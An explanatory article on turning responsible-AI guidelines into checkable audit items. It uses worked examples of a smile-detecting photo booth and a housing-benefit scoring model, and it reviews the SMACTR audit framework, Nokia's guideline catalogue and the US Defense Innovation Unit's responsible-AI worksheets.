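# Turning responsible-AI guidelines into audit items: harms, mitigation, documentation and rollback

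## From a guideline to something an auditor can check

Responsible AI usually refers to the effort to build and run AI systems in ways that respect human rights and democratic values. Much of that effort has gone into guidelines, which are general instructions to the people who build or run a system, such as "identify potential harms" or "make sure the system is fair". Companies, governments, universities and charities have written many of them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 initiatives with such statements and noted that their principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted that the resemblance would help much, because AI development lacked the common aims, long-standing professional norms, legal accountability and proven methods for putting principles into practice that medicine has.

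Auditing is one proposed remedy, but an auditor cannot check a guideline such as "the system should be fair" because nobody has defined what counts as failing. Someone must first rewrite the guideline as an audit item that names a part of the system, the condition that part must meet, the evidence required and the rule for passing. Most of the difficulty is in this rewriting, and a single catalogue can contain 22 guidelines that need it.

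### The chain from guideline to verdict

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, invented a photo-booth company that wants its cameras to fire when the customer smiles. A smile detector is about as harmless as AI gets. Even so, it can shut out autistic customers, or people who grew up where nobody smiles for a formal portrait. Suppose the company has adopted the guideline "the system should be fair" and decides to look at age first. (All the figures in this table are imaginary.)

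| Step | What it is | In the photo booth |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A general instruction | The system should be fair |
| Requirement | A specific condition on a named part of the system | The detector's miss rate for smiling customers aged 60 and over may differ from the rate for younger ones by at most 3 percentage points; the head of the vision team answers for it |
| Control | A measure that the team puts in place to meet the requirement | No new version ships before it passes the age test |
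| Evidence | What the auditor relies on | 2,000 photographs of smiling people, half from each age group; the archived detector; the log of the team's own test |
| Test | A comparison of the evidence with the requirement | The auditor reruns the detector, which misses 50 of 1,000 younger smiles and 110 of 1,000 older ones |
| Verdict | A finding under a rule fixed beforehand | 5% against 11%, a gap of 6 points: fail |

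The audit item replaces the vague word "fair" with a metric (the miss rate), a dataset, a threshold and an owner, and the verdict depends on all four. If the company hadn't specified the metric, it could have counted false alarms instead, and the detector might have passed. Without a threshold, an auditor couldn't tell whether a gap of 6 points was a failure. The size of the dataset matters too. With 1,000 photographs in each group, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.2 points, so a gap of 6 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 in each group, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, and chance could reasonably explain the gap.

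An audit item covers only what it specifies. Nobody measured how the detector treats autistic people, so a pass would have meant little to an autistic customer.

The item in the table concerns one system component, the model. A system component is any part that an auditor can examine separately, including the data, the surrounding software, the logs, the monitoring and human procedures, such as what the booth's attendant does when the camera does not take a picture. After a fail, the team needs a mitigation, which is a change meant to make an identified harm less likely or less severe. Raji and colleagues suggest retraining the detector on more varied faces, or leaving the smile trigger off until the customer opts in. A guardrail is a limit or check that blocks, flags or stops a system when its behaviour leaves an accepted range. Here it might bring back an ordinary shutter button after ten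 seconds without a picture. Rollback means returning the running system to an earlier version, such as last month's detector. Reproducibility means being able to obtain the same system or result again from the records kept. The auditor could rerun the test only because the company had kept the old detector and the photographs.

### Audits, assurance and two kinds of evidence

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in findings. Raji and colleagues cite a software-engineering standard under which somebody independent checks whether software, and the way people produce it, follows the relevant rules and plans. Assurance is broader. It covers both how people built a system and what the system does, and assessors can repeat it during development. An audit of the photo booth might cover only the age test, while assurance would also cover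 how the team chose the photographs and whether the next version did better.

An evaluation's independence depends on who does it. In a self-assessment, the team responsible for the system answers the questions. In an internal audit, a separate group of employees does the evaluation, and in an external audit, outsiders do. Outsiders have credibility and have made some of the best-known findings, including that commercial face-analysis systems have much higher error rates on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders can often only send inputs to a finished product and examine the outputs. Companies tend to guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets, and the product has usually reached the public by the time outsiders can test it.

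Internal auditors can see nearly everything, and early enough to stop a launch, but they work for the company they are judging. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies seldom publish the results. The only obvious remedy is to give outsiders more access.

Auditors collect two kinds of evidence. Process evidence shows that somebody carried out a step, and includes signed harm assessments, minutes of review meetings and completed checklists. Outcome evidence shows how the system behaves, such as its measured error rates by group. People easily confuse the two because well-kept records look like proof that the system behaves well. Raji and colleagues borrow a comparison from environmental studies, of a power plant that runs with perfect reliability and passes every engineering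 check while it pollutes the river.

In a 2018 experiment, McNamara and colleagues gave software engineers and computer science students eleven ethical decisions to make. Showing people the code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional body for computing, had virtually no effect on what they chose. A company could truthfully have recorded that all of them had read the code, but anyone who inferred from that record that they made better decisions would have been wrong.

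Outcome evidence also has gaps. It describes one version of a system, on one dataset, on the day of the test, and later customers may differ from the people in that dataset. A test also can't show whether the people in the photographs agreed to their use, or which objections the team heard and dismissed. An auditor has to use documents and interviews to find that out.

### Requirements written to be checked

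One way to make a guideline auditable is to allow only requirements that someone can check. *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes this approach to responsible AI (RAI) as a pattern, or a reusable solution to a recurring problem. At the start of development, the team turns a general principle into requirements that suit the particular system and its field. It attaches acceptance criteria to each requirement so that a person or a machine can later check whether the finished system complies. The team must revise any requirement that nobody can check, or remove it from the specification.

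That last rule is useful but risky. CSIRO concedes that the pattern is hard to apply to intangible matters such as human-centred values. A team in a hurry will find it easier to delete such a requirement than to rework it, and over time the specification will fill up with requirements that are easy to count. However, the pattern allows a person to do the checking, so a requirement can be checkable without statistics, such as "Three people who use wheelchairs each complete a session in the booth without help." Writing such requirements takes more thought than setting a threshold, and CSIRO lists the extra work of defining acceptance criteria among the pattern's drawbacks.

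In 1996, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted by Verma and colleagues). Somebody has to agree what will count as knowledge about the organisation, and the organisation has to produce it. For example, the photo-booth company had no miss rate by age until it needed one for the audit.

Producing a measure can change what is being measured. A summary of Power's research prepared for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes organisations that reshaped themselves around numerical performance measures so that inspectors could inspect them. It gives the example of value-for-money audits, which were supposed to examine whether policies worked but tended to examine measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. An AI audit can similarly end up checking how many harm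 assessments the team has filed instead of whether the system harms people.

Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, raises a further worry about organisations that run on algorithms. Their auditors need algorithms too, and if the audit tool becomes one more app plugged into the client's system, the evidence no longer comes from an independent source. Power offers this as a provocation and leaves other researchers to find out how far it has happened.

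### Google's internal audit framework

The photo booth example comes from an early attempt to work through the whole chain inside a company. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a dedicated internal team should test each product against the company's own declared principles before launch. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

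During scoping, the auditors confirm which principles apply and assess whom the product might affect. In the mapping stage, they record who built what and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. Next they collect documents, including a model card, which describes how a model was developed and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which provides similar information about a dataset. In the photo-booth case, the datasheet already gives cause for concern, because about 78% of the faces in the training photographs belong to people aged 45 or younger. The auditors then test the detector with inputs chosen to make it fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles and agree on a mitigation plan with the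 engineers.

An audit can also lead a company to abandon the product. Raji and colleagues apply the same stages to a second fictional client, which wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A missed case may lead to a child's death, and a false alarm may break up a family. They conclude that the company might have to stall or cancel the project.

The framework leads from a principle to a test result, but it is weaker on how to judge that result. Engineers who learn that their model works less well for some groups will want to know, in the paper's words, "how close to parity is necessary to say the classifier is acceptable?" Raji and colleagues reply that safety engineers set thresholds for tolerable risk and that ethics could develop something similar, but they do not propose a threshold. The 3-point limit for the photo booth is arbitrary, and a real company's might be too. The audit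 also depends on which principles a company declares, and undemanding ones are easy to meet. Because both clients are fictional, the paper explains how such an audit would run but provides no evidence that it catches harms in practice.

### Why guidelines often fail to reach practice

Most guidelines never reach the point where people dispute a threshold. In *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 466 search results for published criticisms of responsible-AI principles. They extracted 13 limitations and kept the five that were clearly defined and appeared in at least ten sources. These five are therefore the most common complaints, but not necessarily the most important.

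Two of them concern the step from guideline to requirement. First, guidelines meant to cover every kind of system are written in abstract terms. A principle such as Microsoft's "AI systems should treat all people fairly" leaves each team to choose among definitions of fairness that can contradict one another. Second, values conflict. For example, opening up the training data helps transparency but may hurt privacy. When there is no agreed ranking of values, Sadek and colleagues expect companies to resolve such conflicts in the way that least disrupts their own goals.

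Inclusivity and users' well-being are hard to test because nobody has a good metric for them, so companies fall back on speed, accuracy and clicks. Requirements also lack owners because the work is fragmented. Separate teams in separate countries collect the data, label it and train the model, some of the labellers are gig workers whom no one can trace afterwards, and everyone assumes responsible AI is someone else's job. Another complaint is that few people inside companies argue for the guidelines and little happens to anyone who ignores them. Algorithmic impact assessments, questionnaires about a system's possible effects on society, were meant to help with accountability, but Sadek and colleagues found that they can become checklists that staff rush through.

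Some of this has improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI commercially. In the early studies, fairness testing was mostly improvised by motivated individuals or done by teams after a scandal. Studies since 2023 describe in-house procedures and specialist jobs, and some firms now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. But the old obstacles persist. More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack expertise in responsible AI, even when it is part of their job. More than 120 report that companies prioritize other AI development over this work, and over 100 report that the available guidelines and tools are too general for the task at hand.

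The shortage of expertise affects what an auditor receives. One study in the review describes practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although other columns can carry much the same information. An auditor who saw only the final report would have no way to tell that its measurements, though real, were the wrong ones for judging fairness. Of the 161 papers Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is a good guide to what practitioners say about their work but a poor guide to which remedies change the systems they build.

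This literature commonly refers to a "gap" between principles and practice, but some researchers think the word is misleading because it suggests two separate, fixed places joined by a one-way bridge. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, spent time with three startups that were working on their principles and found that principles and practices developed together, in no fixed order, and kept changing. Herzog and Blank, in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, object to the demand for clearly actionable rules because they think it is likely to reduce ethics to one more technical adjustment. In *Responsible AI Practices*, a survey of the field, Ruster compares practice to steering a ship, where the effect of each turn of the wheel informs the next.

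Three startups are a small sample, and all had chosen to work on their principles, but the description also fits the invented photo booth. One option Raji and colleagues list after the failed tests is to redefine the product, so that a smile counts as a favourable pose for a photograph and no longer as a sign of emotion. The chain then runs backwards, from test to requirement. The team may have honestly learned from the test, or it may be changing the requirement to excuse the failure. An auditor can tell which only if the company kept the earlier wording, with the date of the change and the reason for it.

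## A catalogue of 22 guidelines, and four of them rewritten as audit items

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs wanted a list of guidelines that engineers, designers and managers could all use and that took account of existing standards and law. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) presents 22 short instructions, each with an example, under six headings: intended uses, harms, system, data, oversight and team. Verma and colleagues count the catalogue among the tools for rapid internal auditing. The catalogue gives an auditor a good list of subjects to ask about, but almost no criteria that a system could pass or fail.

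### How the researchers built the catalogue

The researchers began with 17 papers on responsible AI, mainly from computer science conferences. They chose papers they considered foundational rather than searching the literature systematically. They listed the actions these papers recommended and merged the duplicates. For example, four of the papers warned that biased data could affect a model, and the researchers combined these warnings into one instruction to report what the datasets contain. This left 16 actions, which they called techniques.

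The list then went through eleven revisions. AI researchers and developers tried to apply each technique to their current projects, pointed out vague wording and asked for examples. In eight one-hour panels, experts on technical standards compared the list with eight AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), on subjects such as risk management and bias. The comparison led to six new guidelines, on ethics committee approval, code review, feedback mechanisms, safe decommissioning, new documentation after every update, and team diversity. The number of participants is unclear, because Constantinides and colleagues report ten interviewees and four standards experts in their introduction but five interviewees and two experts in their description of the method.

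Finally, the researchers labelled each guideline with the project phases and jobs it applies to. Twenty of the 22 still apply to an engineer during development, so the sorting does not shorten the list much.

### Leaving out "how"

Every guideline states what to do but not how to do it. The researchers took this rule from a classification of behaviour-change techniques, which isolates the "active ingredient" of each technique. They compare the distinction to the one in software engineering between a program's requirements (the "what") and its design (the "how").

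The rule helps because a guideline that names no tool or metric goes out of date more slowly, and a manager can follow it as easily as an engineer can. But the line between "what" and "how" is hard to draw. For example, one guideline is to report results separately for groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. *A Method for Generating Dynamic Responsible AI Guidelines for Collaborative Action* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2023), which first described the catalogue, gives particular fairness metrics as an example of "how". The 2024 version gives the same metrics as an example of "what".

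An auditor needs the metric either way. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audit standards for software that analyses DNA evidence, cites an earlier demand that audit requirements be "verifiable or observable conditions", so that the auditor can form an unambiguous opinion. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists what auditors should settle before they choose a test, including the system's boundary and operating conditions, the metrics and the decision criteria.

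The catalogue leaves these choices to the company, which could make them after the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends fixing the questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone knows the results.

### Article numbers from a draft law

The catalogue also links each guideline to articles of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Two of the researchers read all 85 articles of the European Commission's 2021 draft and found 22 that matched at least one guideline. The final law, adopted in 2024, has 113 articles, and many of the article numbers in the catalogue no longer match it.

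For example, the catalogue links guideline 3, on identifying harms, to Article 65. In the draft, that article covered how national authorities should deal with AI systems that present a risk. In the final law, Article 65 sets up a European AI board, and the procedure for risky systems is in Article 79. The catalogue also links the guidelines on team diversity and staff training to Article 69, which used to cover voluntary codes of conduct. Article 69 now covers member states' access to a pool of experts, and the codes are in Article 95. Some numbers stayed the same, including Article 9 on risk management and Article 10 on data. But legislators reworded many articles, so a guideline may no longer match its article even where the number is still correct.

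The matches were a matter of judgement. In 2023, Constantinides and colleagues linked guideline 6, on documentation, to the draft's article on accuracy and cybersecurity, and guideline 19, on monitoring, to the one on human oversight. By 2024 they had replaced both links with sets of other articles, although the wording of the two guidelines had not changed. The mapping can help a team decide which parts of the law to read, but it is not proof that following a guideline satisfies the articles matched to it.

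### The user study and the tool

To evaluate the guidelines, the researchers put them on illustrated digital cards in a web tool. Fourteen researchers, engineers, designers and managers from a large technology company spent up to 20 minutes with the cards and up to 20 with Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, while thinking about their own projects. They rated both on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The guidelines averaged 66 and the checklist 44. The standard deviations were 16 and 21 points, which makes the standard error of the difference roughly 7 points, so the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The format may explain some of the gap, because the guidelines came with pictures and a progress counter, while the checklist was a web page of items.

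Participants nevertheless found the checklist relevant for audits, formal processes and certification, where it could act as a "safeguard". The two results are compatible because a list of specific items, though it may be tedious to work through, gives an inspector more to check.

Twelve of the 14 participants thought the guidelines raised awareness or helped them learn, and ten thought the guidelines matched current regulations. The participants had seen only excerpts from the draft Act and summaries of the ISO standards, so their agreement is weak evidence that the guidelines match the regulations.

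The tool relies on the user's answers, which nobody checks. It first asks whether the team has implemented a guideline. If the user answers yes and describes how, the tool files the card under "successfully implemented". If the user answers no, the tool asks whether the team should implement the guideline in a future version, and a second no sends the card to "inapplicable". A team that knows a guideline applies but doesn't intend to follow it can record this only under "inapplicable".

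The tool then turns the answers into a PDF report, which an auditor can treat as a list of claims to test. The report is process evidence from a self-assessment, and it was not meant to be harsh. While the researchers were designing the tool, one practitioner asked for a score for how responsible a system was. Another did not want the tool to leave people anxious or feeling that they had fallen short, though an auditor sometimes has to tell people that they have.

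Software can also base its verdicts on tests. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard that runs benchmarks on a language model and labels each requirement as failed, degraded, uncovered or healthy. A reviewer can open any result to see which benchmarks produced the score. This provides outcome evidence, but only for requirements that can be turned into benchmarks, which rules out items such as ethics committee approval.

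Constantinides and colleagues acknowledge that their list of guidelines may be incomplete and that their participants were mostly men from one research-focused company. They also concede that the interviews show how easy the guidelines are to use but give no direct evidence of whether the guidelines work. To find out, researchers would have to follow many projects for a long time, some with the tool and some without. Staff may also avoid the guidelines if they fear being blamed for what they write.

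### Four guidelines for a housing office

Imagine a city housing office that receives 2,000 applications for housing benefit a month. A model scores each application for the likelihood that it contains an error, and the 200 highest scores go to caseworkers, who ask the tenants for further proof of income. The office pays everyone else within two weeks. A review can take several weeks longer, and a tenant on a low income may fall behind with the rent. (The office, the model and all the figures in the rest of this example are the author's illustration.)

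The table turns four of the guidelines into audit items for this system.

| | 3. Identify harms | 5. Mitigate harms | 6. Document the system | 19. Monitor, with guardrails or rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The procedure for listing harms, from application to payment | The review queue and the payment software | The model, its input data and the surrounding software | The monitoring software and the staff who can switch versions |
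| Condition | Two teams list harms separately before launch and together find at least 80% of the estimated total | At most 5% of reviewed tenants with correct claims wait more than 21 days for a payment | An engineer from outside the team can recompute any score from the past 12 months | If caseworkers find errors in fewer than 20% of selected applications over four weeks, automatic selection stops; staff can restore the previous version within one working day |
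| Evidence | Both original lists, with dates; the merged list; a separate list from tenants | Payment records from before and after the mitigation | Archived model, code, settings, inputs and monthly cut-off scores | Monitoring log, alarm records and version history |
| Test | The auditor estimates how many harms are missing, and looks for each of the tenants' harms in the merged list | The auditor recalculates the waiting times | The engineer reruns 100 applications that the auditor has drawn at random | On a copy of the system, the auditor enters review results with an error rate of 10% and times the response |
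| Pass rule | Estimated coverage of at least 80%, and no serious harm from the tenants' list is missing | 5% or fewer, and the mitigation causes no new serious harm that lacks its own mitigation | All 100 scores and selections match; a missing record makes the item undecidable, which is not a pass | Selection stops without human action, the earlier version runs again within one working day, and the log shows no missed alarm |

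Another office might reasonably choose 10% or 30 days, and would have to defend its choice to the tenants.

### Identifying harms and estimating how many are missing

A team could list a single harm and truthfully report that it had followed guideline 3. The auditor wants to know how many harms the list leaves out, but there is no way to count harms that no one has identified.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch carries marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) traces its use in software inspection to Bell Labs, where researchers treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

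Suppose one team at the housing office lists 20 harms and another lists 15, and 10 harms appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the harms there are, and it found 20, the total must be 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different harms. By this estimate the teams have missed five and found 83%, which meets the 80% condition.

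For small numbers, a correction by the statistician Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 = 29.5. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48,000 two-person inspections and found that Chapman's estimator was the best of six as a guide to whether a document needed another inspection. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the standard error in the housing example is about 3.4 harms, so a true total of 36 would not be surprising.

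The assumptions seldom hold. The formula requires that all harms be equally easy to find and that each team find them independently of the other. Two teams of data scientists from the same office will probably both think of biased training data and both forget the tenant who cannot read the letter. Their lists then overlap because they think alike, not because each list is nearly complete, and the estimated total comes out too low.

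The next table shows how large the error can be when there are actually 40 harms, 16 of them obvious and 24 obscure.

| | Obvious harms | Obscure harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| First team finds | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| On both lists | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| On neither list | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Formula gives | 12 × 12 / 9 = 16 | 8 × 3 / 1 = 24 | 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 |

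The formula is accurate when applied separately to the obvious harms and the obscure ones, but not when applied to the combined lists, which are all the auditor has. The teams have missed 15 harms rather than five, and 14 of them are obscure. Their real coverage is 62.5%, so they should fail.

Studies of software inspection have found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software work does not fully meet its assumptions. Rong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Confidence with Capture-recapture Estimation*, found signs of dependence between inspectors in most of the published datasets they examined. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate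 enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger view two-person estimates more favourably, partly because they also evaluate the decisions based on those estimates. An estimate that is 20% too low can still lead to the right decision if the true coverage is well above the threshold.

The estimate is therefore better evidence that the housing office's list is incomplete than that it is complete. The method tends to underestimate how many harms are missing, so if the estimate is still high, the teams have more work to do. But if the teams have divided the subject between them, with lawyers listing legal harms and engineers listing technical ones, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

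An auditor can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent, so a third list helps. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of a field that uses the method to count cases of disease, recommends at least three sources for this reason. The third list should come from people who think differently from the first two teams. *Reality Check* (2025) makes a similar case for including the public in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail, because they may notice failures that experts do not anticipate. Suppose the housing office's tenants list 16 harms, and the two teams had found only 10 of them, or 62.5%, well below the estimated 83%. Sixteen harms are too few to show that the estimate is wrong, but the auditor has a reason to distrust it.

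Nokia now offers ExploreGen, which uses a language model to identify an AI application's potential uses and risks. If both teams started with the same list from such a tool, much of their overlap would come from the tool.

Somebody also has to decide which harms are the same. "Late payment" and "rent arrears", for example, could be one harm or two. Finding 12 matches instead of 10 lowers the estimated total to 25 and raises coverage to 92%, while finding eight raises the total to 37.5 and lowers coverage to 72%. Whoever does the matching should therefore belong to neither team and record each decision. The formula also counts an eviction and a badly worded letter as one harm each, so the pass rule deals with serious harms separately.

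### Mitigating a harm

Under Guideline 5, teams should "develop strategies to mitigate identified harms or risks". A written plan would satisfy the literal wording. The audit item is stricter, because the auditor checks whether tenants now wait less.

Suppose the office starts sending a provisional payment on day 14 whenever a review is still open. In the quarter before the change, caseworkers reviewed 600 applications and found 420 of them correct, but 126 of those 420 tenants (30%) had waited more than 21 days. In the quarter after the change, caseworkers again found 420 correct applications, and only 21 tenants (5%) had waited that long, so the office met its target.

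However, the payment records show that 60 tenants whose claims did contain errors were overpaid and now owe the office money. For somebody on a low income, a sudden debt can be as damaging as a late payment. The item fails until the office adds this harm to its list and acts to reduce it, for example by spreading the repayments over a year.

The auditor must also check when the office starts counting the wait. If it counts from the day a caseworker marks an application complete, rather than the day the tenant sends it, staff can shorten the official wait by marking applications later.

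All of this covers only one harm, so a list of 25 harms could need 25 such items. An auditor with limited time would probably test the items for every serious harm and a sample of the rest.

### Documenting the system

Under Guideline 6, teams should document all components "to enable reproducibility and scrutiny". The catalogue's example lists diagrams, flowcharts, model types, versions and hardware. The housing office could supply all of these and still be unable to explain why it selected a particular tenant in March. To explain the selection, it needs the tenant's data, the model and the settings as they were at the time. It also needs that month's cut-off score, because selection depends on how everyone else scored.

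The audit item therefore requires a rerun. This is a fairly modest test, since retraining the model from scratch would take many more records than recomputing its scores. If all 100 randomly chosen applications match, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the year's applications would fail to match. (If 3% did fail, the chance of drawing 100 good ones in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

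Now suppose the inputs for four of the 100 applications are missing, so the auditor cannot tell whether those four scores were right. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that take actions, treats an assessment as undecidable when required evidence is missing. Reporting this separately from a fail is useful because the remedy is better records, not necessarily a better model. But an undecidable result must not count as a pass, or the office could protect itself by keeping poor records.

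Even a clean pass applies only to the system the auditor examined. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) provides a checklist for deciding whether two systems count as the same for regulatory purposes, so that evidence about one can carry over to the other. One condition is that they have the same intended purpose. If they count as the same, the file must explain why, specify which tests and documents remain usable, and set a period of validity and the events that trigger a new check. If the housing office began using its scores to refer tenants for fraud investigation, the old evidence would no longer be enough, because the purpose would be new even though the model was identical.

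### Monitoring, guardrails and rollback

Guideline 19 tells teams to monitor metrics continuously and to use "guardrails or rollbacks" to keep a system's output in a desired range. It does not specify the metrics, the range or what "continuously" means.

A badly chosen metric makes monitoring worthless. The housing office selects the 200 highest-scoring applications out of 2,000 each month, so the share it selects would stay at 10% even if the model began to score at random. The share of selected applications in which caseworkers find errors is more informative. It is normally 30%, and a sharp fall would suggest that the model no longer picks out the right applications. But that share could stay at 30% while the office reviewed more single parents, so it would need another metric to notice that shift.

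The office also has too few reviews for continuous monitoring, since caseworkers complete only about ten a working day. With ten reviews, the standard error of a 30% error rate is about 14 percentage points, so a daily alarm would often go off for no reason. With 200 reviews, or about four weeks' work, the standard error is about 3 points, and a fall to 20% would stand out. But a faulty model could then run for a month or more before the alarm went off, especially since each review takes weeks to finish.

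The guideline says "or", so a team could satisfy it with a guardrail and no means of rollback. The audit item requires both. When the guardrail stops the model, the office chooses 200 applications at random until staff have restored the previous version, which they can do only if somebody has kept that version working. The auditor tests the response on a copy of the system because a log without alarms could mean either that nothing went wrong all year or that the alarm does not work.

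Restoring last month's model also doesn't help tenants whose payments the faulty version has already delayed. The office would have to find their applications and deal with them first, which requires the records it should keep under guideline 6.

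## Worksheets for United States defence projects

The Nokia tool accepts whatever its users type. The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies it was paying similar questions, and its staff could ask for a better answer. The unit adapts commercial technology for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which Johnson and Hanna list in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024). "Responsible" means that staff use judgement and remain answerable for AI systems. "Equitable" means that they take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, and "reliable" calls for testing within well-defined uses. "Governable" means that the department can switch off a system that behaves in unintended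 ways.

Companies that worked with the DIU wanted something more concrete. In Brookings' *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice* (2022), a panel transcript, Jared Dunnmon, then the unit's technical director for AI, recalled their reaction as "what does this mean I actually have to do?" The unit responded in November 2021 with guidelines and three worksheets, for planning, development and deployment. Vergun reports in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that the unit worked on them for 18 months with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and intended them only for its own projects.

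Those projects move fast. The unit aims to sign a contract within 90 days of advertising a problem, and the company then spends one or two years on a prototype. If the prototype meets the success criteria of the military office that wants it, the department can buy the product at scale without inviting other bids, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021).

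### What the worksheets ask

The vendor, the military office (the "defence partner") and the DIU's program manager answer the questions together. The last column of the table shows who is likely to have the information.

| Subject | Question | A usable answer | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What is the task, how will the team measure performance, and how well does the present method work? | One figure for the new system and one for the present method | The defence partner for the present method, the vendor for the system |
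| Data ownership | Who owns the data, who may use it, where did it come from, and is it relevant? | A source and a set of rights for each dataset | Whoever supplies the data |
| Responsibility | Who owns the mission, and who can make and certify changes to the system? | Named people or posts with the necessary authority | The defence partner and the vendor's managers |
| Harm modelling | Whom could the system harm, how badly, and how probably? | A list of harms with an estimate of likelihood and size for each | All three groups, and the people affected |
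| Monitoring | How will the team measure and report performance after deployment? | A procedure, a person to carry it out and money to pay for it | The vendor's engineers and the partner's budget holder |
| Rollback | How will the team find errors, correct them and restore an earlier version? | A procedure that works on the partner's own computers | The vendor's engineers and the partner's system operators |

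The baseline matters because a system's value depends on how well people already do the job, so a mediocre system can be valuable for one job while a very good one may add nothing to another. Dunnmon also told Federal News Network that a team without a clear task, metric and benchmark can't judge whether the rest of the work is worth doing.

At the Brookings panel, Dunnmon applied the questions to a project on criminal organisations. The software reads millions of documents and builds a knowledge graph, which links people, places and companies through relationships such as a marriage or an investment. To measure its value, the team can take a set of known cases and record how many the analysts find with the software, and how quickly. But the graph may depend on hundreds of models, and it is hard to work out how a fault in one affects what the analysts find.

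Harm modelling for this project has to include anyone an investigation might affect, most of whom will never hear of the software. To help analysts catch errors, the software shows the document behind each link so that they can decide whether to believe the link. Dunnmon said rollback is usually easy with commercial tools, but government software doesn't always allow for it. The team had not yet deployed the system, so the example shows how people planned to answer the questions but not whether those answers worked in practice.

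The development worksheet also covers protection against manipulated data and preparation for outside audits. After deployment, the team is supposed to repeat its checks on the task, data, harms and system performance for as long as the system runs.

The answers can also lead a team to give up on AI. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that some people doubted an AI system was worth the trouble once they saw what it took to maintain one, and that they might be right. Bryce Goodman, who helped write the guidelines, said that they would not solve every problem and could not reliably fix biased data, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

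### What the unit learned in 2022

Eleven vendors tried the worksheets in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* is unusually frank about how that went.

The legal problems began when one vendor was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias, for fear of revealing trade secrets about its algorithm. The unit resolved this by promising confidentiality and accepting a description of the vendor's metrics instead of the source code, though this was weaker evidence than being able to rerun the tests.

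Other companies weren't sure whether the guidelines were law. They were not, but a contract could require a vendor to follow them. The usual proof of compliance was a completed worksheet accepted by the DIU. According to the review, success "does not mean that issues have been resolved", only that the team has raised and recorded them.

The unit also wanted vendors to be able to admit weaknesses without legal or contractual penalty. This is sensible if the aim is to hear about problems, but it means the worksheet alone gives vendors little reason to fix the weaknesses they admit.

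The unit advised including the work in the contract from the start, with a timetable and a price. It estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, or six to 18 hours for all three, and that risky projects would take longer. Several vendors' first answers were too short to assess. Harm modelling in particular could need a long answer.

The technical findings were worse. In many cases the department had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a vendor's system after deployment, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves. Its offices rarely budgeted for monitoring. As far as the Defense Innovation Unit knew, nobody in the defence establishment had audited a deployed AI system. The department had also not told vendors which of several competing technical standards to follow.

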